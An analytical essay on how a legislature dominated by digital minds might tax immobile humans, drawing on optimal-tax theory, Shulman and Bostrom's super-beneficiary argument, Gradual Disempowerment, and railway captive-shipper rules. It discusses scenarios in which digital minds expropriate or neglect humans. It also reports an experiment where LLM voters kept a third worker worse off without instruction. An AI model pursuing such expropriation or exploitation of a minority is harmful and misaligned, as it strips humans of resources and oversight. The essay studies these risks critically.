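The height tax rests on differences in earning power, whereas a surcharge on humans would rest on differences in elasticity. The closest existing parallel to the surcharge is a proposal by the economists Alberto Alesina, Andrea Ichino and Loukas Karabarbounis. In *Gender-Based Taxation and the Division of Family Chores* (2011), they argued for taxing women's earnings at a lower rate than men's because women's decisions about work respond more to tax. In their model, this difference results partly from how couples divide the housework, so a lower tax on women can change the division and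 narrow the difference. The mobility of digital minds likewise depends partly on law. A legislature that let them copy themselves freely and change citizenship quickly would have helped create the elasticity that justified their lower rate.

Governments make little use of such tags. Economists have offered two explanations that can be put into the mathematics, and both bear on humans.

Saez and Stantcheva start from horizontal equity, the principle of treating similar people alike. They imagine two groups that differ only in a fixed trait and in their elasticity. If legislators value a dollar equally whoever holds it, the less elastic group pays a higher rate, as in Ramsey's analysis. They then suppose that whenever the rates differ, legislators give weight only to the group paying the higher rate. The best policy is then a single rate, unless a higher rate for the less elastic group would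 leave even that group better off than a single rate would.

This can happen only when the single rate would have to exceed the rate that raises the most revenue from the more elastic group. For digital minds with an elasticity of 1.8, that rate is about 36%. In the two-base example, a single rate of 10% is enough, so legislators who held this view would tax everyone at 10%. If the government needed enough revenue to require a single rate of 50%, they could cut the digital rate to 36%, collect more from digital minds, and lower the human rate to about 47.5%. Humans would then pay a higher rate than digital minds, but a lower rate than under equal treatment.

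Weinzierl (2012), in *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?*, relies instead on equal sacrifice, a principle John Stuart Mill defended. It requires each taxpayer to lose the same amount of welfare in paying for the government. A height tax violates this principle because a tall man gives up more than a short man with the same earning ability. In Weinzierl's simulation, a society that gives some weight to both equal sacrifice and total welfare redistributes a good deal of income and rejects tags for height, gender and race, but keeps one for blindness.

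Blindness remains a basis for benefits because it is closely linked to the ability to earn. Many short men earn more than many tall ones, so a height tax often treats people with equal prospects differently, while a benefit for blind people seldom does. Weinzierl looked for a balance between the two principles that would match American policy, so his simulations show only that equal sacrifice could explain the pattern.

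A surcharge based only on low elasticity does badly on either principle. If a human and a digital mind each own 100 and earn nothing, the human would pay 18 and the digital mind 2, although they have the same means. Legislators could reject this conclusion by arguing that the two are not alike, but they would have to name a difference that matters for fairness. How quickly each could leave the country would be an odd choice, since it would reward the taxpayer who was readier to leave.

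### Being biological as a reason for support

In Hanson's scenario, no human can earn a living wage, while almost every working digital mind can. As a sign of earning power, being biological would then resemble blindness much more than height. Under the theory behind the height tax, money should go to groups with low earning power, so humans would receive payments. In Mankiw and Weinzierl's model, if a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to everyone, the best transfers make average consumption equal in every group, including a group that earns nothing.

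That model ignores property, which most of Hanson's humans live on. A trait that marks people who cannot earn may also mark people who own a great deal, so the same tag could justify a grant or a surcharge, depending on which fact legislators considered. They could avoid this ambiguity by taxing land or wealth at the same rates for everyone and paying a grant to every human. The tax would collect from rich humans, and the grant would support those who own nothing. If the richest human owed 50 in tax and the grant was 5, she would pay 45 overall, while a human with no property would receive 5. This would also avoid a means test that would discourage saving.

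The tag would miss some people in need. A digital mind that newer models had replaced might be as unable to earn as any human, but it would receive nothing. Under equal sacrifice, the case for the tag would weaken as the number of such minds grew, because the government would be treating more people with equal prospects differently. A grant for anyone who could not earn would be fairer, but the government would have to find out who really couldn't.

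It would also have to decide what counts as being unable to earn. Saez and Stantcheva note that voters often distinguish people who cannot work from people who could work but live on benefits instead, and they represent this by giving the second group a weight of zero. If a human could be scanned and earn a living as an em, some digital voters might put her in that group. Others would reply that nobody can reasonably require someone to undergo a procedure she believes would kill her. The grant would also discourage scanning slightly, because anyone who became an em would lose it.

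### Minds that gain more from money

So far, the weights have differed because some people are richer than others or seem more deserving. They could also differ because some minds get more welfare from the same resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that is superhumanly good at deriving welfare from resources.

Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which digital minds might get more well-being than humans from the same resources. Digital minds may need much less energy and space than a human body. Designers could free them from the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, or give them pleasures more intense than any human can feel. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human one would experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year. Because these routes cover so many accounts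 of what makes a life go well, Shulman and Bostrom think at least some of them would probably work.

Suppose, as in their example, that the energy which keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. A given amount of energy then supports 120 times as much digital life. If legislators value every month of life equally and spend their revenue on digital minds, the digital weight is 1 and the human weight is about 0.008. Under the formula, the human tax rate is 83% with an elasticity of 0.2 and 36% with an elasticity of 1.8. The digital rate is zero in either case, so humans would face the higher rate even if they were the more mobile group.

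A utilitarian legislature would go further with wealth that already exists. Shulman and Bostrom say that, from a simple utilitarian point of view, humans ought to hand over all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. This argument is much more dangerous for humans than the elasticity argument, because it would still apply even if humans responded strongly to tax.

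However, the argument works only if digital minds gain more than humans do from an additional unit of money, and a mind can have an excellent life without gaining much from more of it. Shulman and Bostrom mention minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for someone to press a particular red button at least once. Once someone has pressed it, more money does nothing for that mind. A legislature could turn the money into welfare only by creating more such minds, and it would do so only if it thought that creating happy minds was as good as benefiting existing ones. Many people reject that view and hold that morality concerns the people who exist or will exist anyway.

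Faster thinking avoids this objection because it benefits a mind that already exists. A digital mind could spend extra money on hardware to experience more years of life per calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gain to be nearly proportional to the cost at low speeds. The usual reason not to give everything to one group is that each extra dollar helps its members less as they get richer. That reason would be weak for a mind that could keep buying more life at nearly the same price.

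Nobody has measured how much welfare a digital mind gets from a unit of computation, or established that it gets any. Legislators with digital voters would have an incentive to assume a high figure. A human weight of 0.008 also depends on treating all months of life as interchangeable, so that ending one human life is acceptable if the energy this frees runs enough digital ones. Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, often forbid taking other people's possessions for such a purpose.

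Granting everyone equal moral status doesn't settle the question either. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. Under this principle, an em and the human it was copied from could have equal status, but the em could still gain more from a unit of money because it costs less to run.

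Familiar policies, such as a universal basic income, could also leave humans without enough to live on if they covered digital minds. If a fund of 1,000 is split equally among 10 humans and 90 digital minds, each gets 10. If the digital minds copy themselves until there are 9,990 of them, each recipient gets 0.1, which may be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a human. Dividing the fund according to how much each recipient benefits would be worse for humans, because it would buy a year of life for a digital mind before it bought a day for a human. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society would have to favour humans, limit copying, or do some of both.

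In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By the utilitarian standard, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving humans nothing. By ordinary human standards, it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the total would be so large. In an economy that doubled every month, 0.01% of output would exceed all of the original output after a little over 13 months.

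The compromise protects humans' standard of living but not most of their property. If humans owned 10% of everything, a legislature could take 99.9% of it and still leave them with their 0.01%. It would also have to ensure that the poorest humans received part of what was left. Shulman and Bostrom compare the arrangement to the protection societies give groups with costly needs, such as elderly and disabled people. They think a future in which both sides do well is easy to describe but hard to make last.

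### A government that gives owners no weight

Korinek and Lockwood's model gives no weight to the welfare of an AI entity that owns all the capital. The AI spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. The government can't tax that spending, but it taxes the remainder and gives all the revenue to humans, who consume it at once.

Suppose that capital of 100 grows to 120 after the AI's spending. At a tax rate of τ, humans consume 120τ this year and the AI keeps 120(1 − τ) to invest. A higher rate gives humans more now and leaves less capital to tax later. If each 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount to human welfare, the best rate is the one that makes this expression as large as possible:

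ln τ + [β/(1 − β)] × ln(1 − τ)

Here β is the human discount factor, the value today of a unit of welfare next year. The first term is the benefit of consuming a larger share every year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The expression is largest when

τ = 1 − β

If humans value welfare next year at 0.96 of welfare now, the rate is 4%. The tax applies to the capital itself as well as to the year's return, so in the example it takes 4.8 out of 120, almost a quarter of the year's growth of 20. Korinek and Lockwood also consider people who are less willing to accept low consumption now in exchange for more later. With growth of 20%, the best rate for them is about 11%, which takes more than half of the growth.

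The roles can also be reversed, in an illustration that is not from the paper. Humans own the capital, a digital legislature gives them no weight, and digital minds consume the revenue. The best rate is again one minus the discount factor, but the discount factor is now that of the digital minds. If they discount the future by 4% per calendar year, they take 4% of the capital a year. If they think a thousand times as fast as humans and discount by 4% for each year they experience, they take 4% about every nine hours. After a month, humans would have roughly 3% of their capital left, or 7% if the economy had doubled in the meantime. Applying the 4% figure to humans therefore requires knowing how patient the legislators would be.

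The mirror image also fails in several other ways, most of them bad for humans. In the original model, humans depend on the AI to make the capital grow because they cannot invest the revenue themselves. But digital minds can, so a legislature that cared only about them could take human capital at once and let digital owners manage it without losing any growth.

The model also excludes land. A government can tax away all land rent now and still collect it later, because the amount of land does not depend on what the owner can reinvest. Korinek and Lockwood accept rates close to 100% on economic rents that a government can identify, and much of what humans own might be land.

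The government in the model taxes capital because it cannot tax what the AI spends, but it could tax what humans spend. Korinek and Lockwood point out that taxing the AI's spending would be the better policy if it were possible. A digital legislature following their reasoning would therefore choose a tax on humans' consumption over an annual tax on humans' capital, though it could set the rate very high.

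The final difference is moral. A weight of zero is reasonable if the model's AI has no welfare, or if it stands for a few owners so rich that more consumption means little to them. Humans do have welfare, and those with little property would feel every unit of consumption they lost. The mathematics would work just as well if a digital legislature gave humans a weight of zero, but the legislature would need a different justification.

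### What AI systems do when they set taxes

Researchers have let AI systems design taxes in simulated economies, which gives some evidence about how an AI that sets taxes behaves. In each case, the researchers gave the system its goal.

*The AI Economist* (2020) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Simulated workers learned to earn a living, and a simulated planner learned to tax them. The planner aimed to maximise productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. Compared with an economy without taxes, its policy raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product rose by roughly 31%. Every tax system in the study lowered productivity, so a planner that aimed only at productivity would have done best to abolish taxes.

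A later paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (2021), trained planners to maximize either the product of equality and productivity or total welfare with more weight on people with low incomes. The planners set different taxes depending on the aim. In an economy of four workers, they beat a tax based on a standard formula by Saez by over 12% on the product and over 8% on weighted welfare. The Saez tax always did better than the American federal schedule on weighted welfare, but often did worse on the product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that these rankings hold only if people have no ways of responding beyond those in the simulation. The simulation did not let workers emigrate by copying a file, as an AI might.

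More recent systems use language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model play both the planner who set taxes and up to a hundred workers with different occupations and opinions. The planner came within 10% to 35% of the welfare achieved by taxes based on Saez's method. Its instructions were to divide each worker's welfare by that worker's pre-tax income and add up the results.

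That instruction would have strange results for retired humans. If income means wages, a human who earns nothing gets unlimited weight, because the planner divides by zero. If income includes rent and dividends, a human who receives 100 counts for a tenth as much as an em who earns 10. This choice of definition would matter more to humans than any elasticity, and a programmer could make it in one line of code without intending to favour anyone.

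*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of how much the aim matters. It compares the policies a language model chose when it could first try them out in a simulation of the American economy with those it chose without the simulation. When the aim was to maximise economic output, the model with the simulation generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and output was 8.89% higher. When the aim was to maximise welfare, it chose higher and more progressive taxes, and welfare was 34.40% higher but output was 11.11% lower. The model and the simulated economy were the same in both cases, so the aim accounts for the opposite shifts in taxes.

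These numbers provide little evidence of how heavily such a system would tax people who live on income from property. The workers in *The AI Economist* and *LLM Economist* all earn their income by working. Mi and colleagues built their simulated households from survey data, but about 24% of the real households reported no working hours, while the model predicted only 7%. A planner trained on too few non-workers may wrongly estimate how a tax affects them.

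In one experiment, Karten and colleagues let the simulated workers vote each year on who would set the taxes. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept the third about 25% worse off, though nobody had instructed them to exploit a minority. A single run with three voters and a small language model is weak evidence about a legislature of digital minds. But the election determined the planner's weights in that run, and the outvoted worker could not change them.

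## Legislators who want revenue, and payers who cannot leave

Ramsey's planner needs a fixed sum and stops taxing once it has the money, but a real legislature might keep going. Its members may want money for their supporters or for projects that few citizens would choose to fund. In that case, a new source of revenue that is easy to raise leads to more spending instead of lower taxes elsewhere. Being immobile would then affect how much humans could lose in total, as well as their share of the tax bill.

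### The rate that raises the most

The rate that raises the most money from a base with elasticity e is 1/(1 + e), as with taxes on people who can emigrate. The table applies this formula to the two bases of 100, assuming that each elasticity is the same at every tax rate.

| | Human base | Digital base |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Rate that raises the most | 83% | 36% |
| Revenue | 58.2 | 16.1 |
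| Deadweight loss | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| Total loss to owners | 73.6 | 25.3 |

Together the two bases yield about 74, although Ramsey's planner needed only 20. A legislature that looked further ahead would take less from humans, because savings respond more over time. With the long-run elasticity of 1.15 estimated for very wealthy Danes, the rate that raises the most revenue falls from 83% to 47%. The rate on bare land stays at 100% however far ahead legislators look.

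The planner and the revenue-maximiser set different rates, but both keep a nine-to-one ratio between humans and digital minds. For each unit that owners keep after tax, the revenue-maximiser takes 5 from humans and about 0.56 from digital minds. Stiglitz describes the same resemblance between governments and private monopolies. In 1956 Marcel Boiteux showed that a regulated utility should cover its fixed costs by following Ramsey's pattern of prices. Economists soon noticed that a monopolist selling several products would choose similar prices, and some concluded that monopoly was less harmful than they had thought.

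Stiglitz gives two reasons why the prices still differ. Unlike a monopolist, a government considers how its prices affect its revenue from other taxes, and it cares who ends up paying. Even a greedy legislature would have the first concern if it controlled every tax, since it would want to protect its other revenue. It would then differ from a benevolent legislature only in how much it wanted to raise and in its lack of concern for who pays.

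### Why citizens might prefer taxes that people can escape

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked what tax rules people would write into a constitution if they expected the government to raise all the money it could. They thought many officials, each pursuing their own interests, could produce this result without consciously aiming at it, much as buyers and sellers produce market prices without intending them.

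The people writing the constitution do not know whether they will be rich or poor, or how easily they will be able to avoid a tax. They do know roughly how much they want the government to spend on public services. Brennan and Buchanan assumed that the government spends a fixed share α of its revenue R on services that citizens want, so that

services = α × R

If α is a half, citizens who want services worth 8 must let the government raise 16. In standard theory R is given, but if the government always raises as much as it can, R depends on which bases the constitution allows it to tax. Citizens should therefore choose bases whose maximum yield is just enough to pay for the services they want.

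This reverses the usual ranking of taxes. A lump-sum tax, which standard theory treats as the ideal, becomes the most dangerous because nothing limits what the government can take. With straight-line demand curves and constant costs, the revenue-maximizing tax causes a deadweight loss equal to half its revenue. If two bases start at the same size, the less elastic one yields more revenue and therefore a larger deadweight loss. The human base also has the larger loss in the table above, where the bases have a different shape.

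Suppose citizens want revenue of about 16. A benevolent government could raise it by taxing the human base at 17%, with a deadweight loss of only 0.3. If the constitution allowed taxes only on the digital base, the same government would have to charge 36%, with a loss of 9.2. But a greedy government free to tax both bases would cost their owners 98.9 in total, and the restriction would cut this to 25.3. If revenue beyond 16 is worth nothing to citizens, the restriction is worthwhile when they put the chance of a greedy government above about 11%.

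Brennan and Buchanan also favoured uniform rates, because a government that can charge each person separately can collect more in total. Under a single rate, people who can avoid the tax protect those who cannot. If humans and digital minds each own 100, the single rate that raises the most revenue is about 72%, so humans gain little. If humans own 10 and digital minds own 190, it is about 38%. Compared with separate rates, the tax on humans falls from 5.8 to 3.5, while the rate on digital minds rises from 36% to 38%. An immobile minority therefore gains most from equal treatment when nearly everyone else is mobile, at least within one country that does not compete with others over rates.

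A digital majority would be hard to persuade to accept these limits on taxation. Brennan and Buchanan's citizens accept limits because any of them might become the helpless taxpayer, but digital minds would know that they were not biological. They might also expect to receive the revenue, which in *The Power to Tax* goes largely to politicians and officials.

Brennan and Buchanan noted that citizens might not mind a greedy government if each had a fair chance of joining it. They gave three reasons why citizens would still want limits: they dislike risk, taxes cause deadweight loss, and people waste resources fighting over an office that brings enormous gains. The first reason doesn't apply to digital minds taxing humans, because they run no risk of becoming biological. The second is weak, because a well-designed tax on human land causes little deadweight loss. The third would still apply,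 since rival groups of digital minds could spend heavily on winning control of the revenue. Some digital minds might also prefer a constitution that put this revenue out of everyone's reach, because they might fear being taxed next.

Humans would have a better chance of obtaining such limits before they became a minority. While they were still the majority, they could write a constitution that allowed only uniform tax rates, or that let the legislature tax only things that digital minds also owned and could withdraw. The protection would last only as long as the constitution was hard for a later majority to amend.

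### When voters already restrain the government

Apolte (2007), in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*, accepted that governments abuse their power to tax, but objected to the assumption that only tax rules restrain them. In one of his models, a government still wants as much revenue as possible, but loses office if it leaves the median voter too badly off. To collect the most before reaching that point, it wastes as little as possible, and so chooses the same mix of taxes as a benevolent government raising the same revenue.

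A limit on one tax then leads the government to raise another until voters are again ready to remove the government. Suppose voters will tolerate a total loss of 30, and the government collects 28 and causes a deadweight loss of 2. If the constitution limits its best tax, it might collect only 24 and cause a deadweight loss of 6. Voters still lose 30, but 4 units that could have funded public spending are now wasted.

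This objection is strong when voters and taxpayers are the same people, but if humans cast 1% of the votes or less, the median voter would rarely be human. The government could raise taxes on digital minds until any further increase would lose it an election, and tax humans at the rate that raised the most money. A constitutional limit on the human rate would then help humans, because the government could not recover the lost revenue from digital minds without being voted out.

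Digital voters might still oppose the limit if taxes on humans funded their public services, because they would then lose those services or have to pay higher taxes to keep them. Apolte's model, in which voters revolt at a fixed point, leaves out this reason to support a high tax on somebody else.

### Why rulers bargain with people who can leave

People with few votes can sometimes influence a government because it needs their money. Bates and Lien (1985) argued in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that governments seeking revenue may offer citizens a say in policy to make them more willing to pay. Citizens tend to get a better bargain when their assets are easier to move. Their model, inspired by the history of parliaments in western Europe, also predicts which groups will gain control over policy.

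Suppose a merchant earns 10 a year more in a kingdom than he could abroad. The king can tax him by up to 10 before he leaves. If the merchant values freedom of worship at 6 a year, the king can grant it and collect up to 16. A landowner values it equally, but he earns his 10 from a field he cannot take with him and could earn nothing abroad. The king can take nearly all of that 10 whether or not he grants the freedom, so he has a financial reason to grant it to the merchant but not to the landowner.

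The king would still build a canal that raised the field's income from 10 to 16, because he could tax the extra 6. A digital legislature seeking revenue would likewise have a reason to protect anything that made human property more valuable. It would have no fiscal reason to provide things that humans enjoy but add nothing to rents or dividends. Clean air might be one of them, if the highest bidders for land were server companies that filtered their own.

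On this view, a human who owned shares she could move abroad would have more influence than one who owned a field of the same value. The influence might be slight in either case, since a threat to withdraw a twentieth of the tax base is much weaker than a threat to withdraw half. The threat would also depend on humans being able to move their wealth out of the legislature's reach, which a tax on residents' worldwide assets is meant to prevent.

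Historians and political scientists disagree about whether parliaments began this way. Boucoyannis argues in *Taxing the rich leads to representative government* that England might not have developed representative government if King John and his successors had not taxed the rich and powerful so heavily. A research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network traces the English Parliament to ties of fiscal dependence between kings and privileged elites in the 1200s, and disputes the common view that parliaments emerge when social groups are strong and rulers are weak and short of money.

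This history offers immobile taxpayers more hope, because much of the English elite's wealth was in land, which they could not move. Boucoyannis adds that a parliament can increase the revenue a state collects, so even a powerful ruler may want one. But medieval kings depended on local landowners to help govern and fight. A digital legislature with complete land and share registers could collect taxes without human help, and might have less reason to summon human representatives.

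Immobile owners may also gain influence outside parliament. Silve writes in *Democratic spillovers* that democratisation occurred only where representative bodies spoke for the owners of the more mobile asset. In Latin America, where wealth was concentrated, big property owners instead had informal ties with autocratic governments. Rich humans might keep similar ties with powerful digital minds, but these would do little for humans with no property to offer.

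Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and cooperation. If AI systems provide these instead, states lose a reason to look after humans, even if nobody sets out to harm them. The danger here is that humans would pay too little of the government's revenue, rather than too much as the inverse-elasticity argument warns.

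While humans own a large share of all wealth, a legislature has a reason to tax them heavily. Once their share falls to 1%, it could lose every human taxpayer with little effect on its revenue. Paying taxes would not give humans much influence in either period, because taxpayers get influence from being able to withhold the money. Political scientists have made a similar point about states that live on oil, where rulers can fund themselves without their citizens' consent. Human-owned land would be an equally reliable source of revenue, and legislators could ignore its owners just as easily.

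A legislature that no longer needed tax revenue from humans might neglect them without taxing them heavily, and those with enough savings could live well. Humans who depended on public grants would be in more danger, because they would need the legislature to keep choosing to help them.

### Captive shippers on American railways

American freight railways, for example, charge high rates to customers who cannot leave, but only up to a limit. A power station beside a single railway line may have no other practical way to get its coal. Regulators call such a customer a captive shipper.

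Railways have large costs, such as tracks and bridges, that hardly change when they run one more train. If every customer paid only the extra cost of its own trains, nobody would pay for the track. The Staggers Act of 1980 freed most railway rates from regulation but kept some protection for captive shippers. In its 1985 *Coal Rate Guidelines*, the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal regulator, accepted Ramsey's reasoning that railways should charge more to customers who respond less to price (Pittman, 2010, *Against the Stand-Alone-Cost Test in U.S. Freight Rail Regulation*).

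The *Guidelines* also set limits. According to InterVISTAS's *An Examination of the STB's Approach to Freight Rail Rate Regulation* (2016), a shipper can challenge a rate only if the shipper has no effective alternative and the rate brings in more than 180% of the service's variable cost. The shipper can then argue that the railway already earns enough, that it is inefficient, or that the rate is above the stand-alone cost.

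The stand-alone cost is what an efficient new railway would have to charge to serve only the shipper and a chosen group of other customers. Suppose a railway spends 100 a year serving a mine and a port together. A separate line would cost 70 for the mine alone or 60 for the port alone. If the mine is captive and the port can use ships, a railway following Ramsey's rule might charge the mine 85 and the port 15. The stand-alone cap would limit the mine's charge to 70. To cover its costs, the railway would then have to charge the port 30, which is what serving the port adds to the cost of serving the mine.

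The idea came from a 1975 paper by the economist Gerald Faulhaber, who asked how much a company could charge a group of customers before it would be cheaper for them to supply themselves. The cap gives captive customers some of the protection they would have if they could leave. It doesn't give them a share of the savings from using a common railway because, as Pittman points out, a shipper who pays the full stand-alone cost gains nothing from sharing the line.

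Working out the cost of an imaginary railway takes a lot of work. The shipper chooses the route and traffic, estimates the locomotives, crews, passing tracks and signals the railway would need, and adds up the cost of building and running it, including taxes and a reasonable return for investors. In a case decided in 1996, West Texas Utilities designed a 1,400-mile railway across five states, from the coal mines of Wyoming's Powder River Basin to eleven power stations. Another shipper designed a 3,000-mile railway, and the regulator's description of it took up almost 100 pages.

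The outcome can depend on small details. Pittman cites a dispute over whether the imaginary trains would wait 30, 45, 60 or 90 minutes when they exchanged traffic with another railway. With large sums at stake, each side gained by adding any complication that moved the estimate in its favour. By 2007, twenty years after a judge feared that the test would become "a full employment bill for economists", a full case cost a shipper nearly $5 million, and a simplified one could cost up to $1 million.

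The Western Fuels Association's case shows how uncertain the result could be. MHL News' *STB Rules Against Coal Rate Cases* reports that the association challenged a charge of $6 a ton for carrying coal 200 miles, or 3 cents per ton per mile. Another shipper challenged a charge of about $18 a ton for 1,200 miles, half as much per mile. The Surface Transportation Board, which had replaced the Commission, ruled against both but let them revise their cases because it had changed parts of its method. According to Pittman, Western Fuels showed in 2009 that its rates had exceeded the stand-alone cost, and the Board then limited them to a multiple of the railway's variable costs.

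Other shippers have won too. In *Texas Municipal Power Agency v. The Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway* (2004), the Surface Transportation Board revised an earlier award to a coal-burning power station in Texas. The Board had found the railway's rate unreasonably high, set maximum rates through 2011 and ordered compensation. But the Department of Transportation said at a hearing (Surface Transportation Board, 2005) that only large shippers with stable traffic brought cases because the test was so expensive.

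The limit based on a railway's overall earnings worked even less well. According to Railway Age's *STB Chided on Rail Revenue Constraint*, regulators never specified how long a railway had to earn enough before the limit applied, so shippers had no usable procedure 37 years after the *Guidelines*.

Pittman also doubted that the stand-alone test had a sound economic basis. Faulhaber's reasoning concerned companies that make no more than a normal profit, and aimed to prevent wasteful competition from new entrants. American railways face no such limit on their total profits, and new competitors rarely build lines. Pittman thought the remaining question was one of fairness, which could not be settled by imagining a railway. He suggested a simple ceiling on the ratio of price to variable cost.

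Attempts to make the process cheaper have had mixed results. A 2015 law requires the Board to keep at least one simpler method for cases in which the full test is too costly, as Judge Smith noted in a 2024 appeal court ruling. In 2022 the Board adopted such a method, Final Offer Rate Review, in which the railway and the shipper each propose a rate and the Board picks one. The Board told the court that small shippers still found the existing process too complex, slow and costly, according to Courthouse News. The court struck down the new method in its 2024 ruling, and the Surface Transportation Board (2025) formally removed it the following May.

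In June 2026 the Surface Transportation Board (2026) listed no pending rate cases. A railway and a shipper had settled a coal case in November 2023. Small shippers' complaints suggest that the cost of bringing a case is at least part of the reason the list is empty, though it could also mean that shippers are content with their rates.

The Board has also proposed making it easier for captive shippers to use a second railway. FreightWaves' *New rule would make it easier for shippers to seek competing rail* explains that the local railway would carry the wagons to an interchange for a fee, and a competitor would take them from there. Shippers would then have an alternative, so the Board would have less need to calculate what a hypothetical competitor would charge.

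### A stand-alone ceiling for humans

A similar ceiling would cap humans' taxes at what their own public services would cost under a separate government. Suppose one government serves everybody for 1,000 a year, while humans could provide their own courts, roads and hospitals for 80 and digital minds could provide theirs for 950. In the earlier example, humans owned a twentieth of all property but paid nearly a third of the tax under the inverse-elasticity rule. That share would be about 320 here, and the ceiling would reduce it to 80.

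If humans paid 80, they would gain nothing from sharing a government. Adding humans to a government that already served digital minds would cost only 50, so any human payment between 50 and 80 would leave both groups at least as well off as they would be apart. Neither elasticities nor the ceiling can determine how to divide the 30 saved by sharing.

Defence would be the hardest cost to estimate. A separate human state might need protection from its digital neighbour, and if the court included that cost, the ceiling could rise to almost any level. The digital majority could then charge humans more by being more threatening. The *Guidelines* avoid a similar problem by assuming that a new railway faces none of the entry barriers that real competitors do. A court would likewise have to assume a peaceful neighbour.

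It would also have to decide which humans to include, and whether to count grants for the poor among their services. Counting the grants would raise the ceiling, but some of the money would return to humans. A ceiling on the group's total would not determine how much each person paid, so a legislature could stay below it while taking everything from a few unpopular landowners.

The ceiling could also block taxes that are not aimed at humans. If the government raised its 1,000 from an equal tax on all land, and humans owned 10% of the land by value, they would pay 100 and exceed the ceiling by 20. Henry George's followers, who believe the surrounding society creates land value, would see no reason to refund the 20. A legislature could avoid the conflict by applying the ceiling only when humans paid more than they would under uniform rates, but humans would then have no protection against a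 very high uniform tax.

The ceiling would be most useful against legislators who raise more than public services cost. In the railway example, the port had to pay at least 30 because the railway had to cover its costs and made no extra profit. A legislature that collected 1,500 for services costing 1,000 could spend the excess on its members' projects. Lowering the human payment to 80 would not force digital minds to pay more, because it could reduce that excess instead.

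Digital economists might make the calculations much cheaper, but this could lead to longer disputes instead of cheaper ones. Railway lawyers and economists kept adding detail because each addition could win money for their side. Humans might do better with a rule like Pittman's, such as one that caps the average human tax rate at one and a half times the average digital rate. A court could check compliance from tax returns, but legislators could still affect the result by choosing what counts as income or wealth.

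Enforcement would be harder than on the railways, where the regulator is separate from both the company and its customers. A legislature that taxed humans would be in the railway's position, and could also rewrite the rules or replace the judges. Humans might have more protection if they had the equivalent of access to a second railway: they could stay in their homes but choose another government to tax them and provide most of their services, and pay the local one a fee for the roads they shared. That would give people who cannot move some of the bargaining power of those who can, but the local legislature would first have to allow it.
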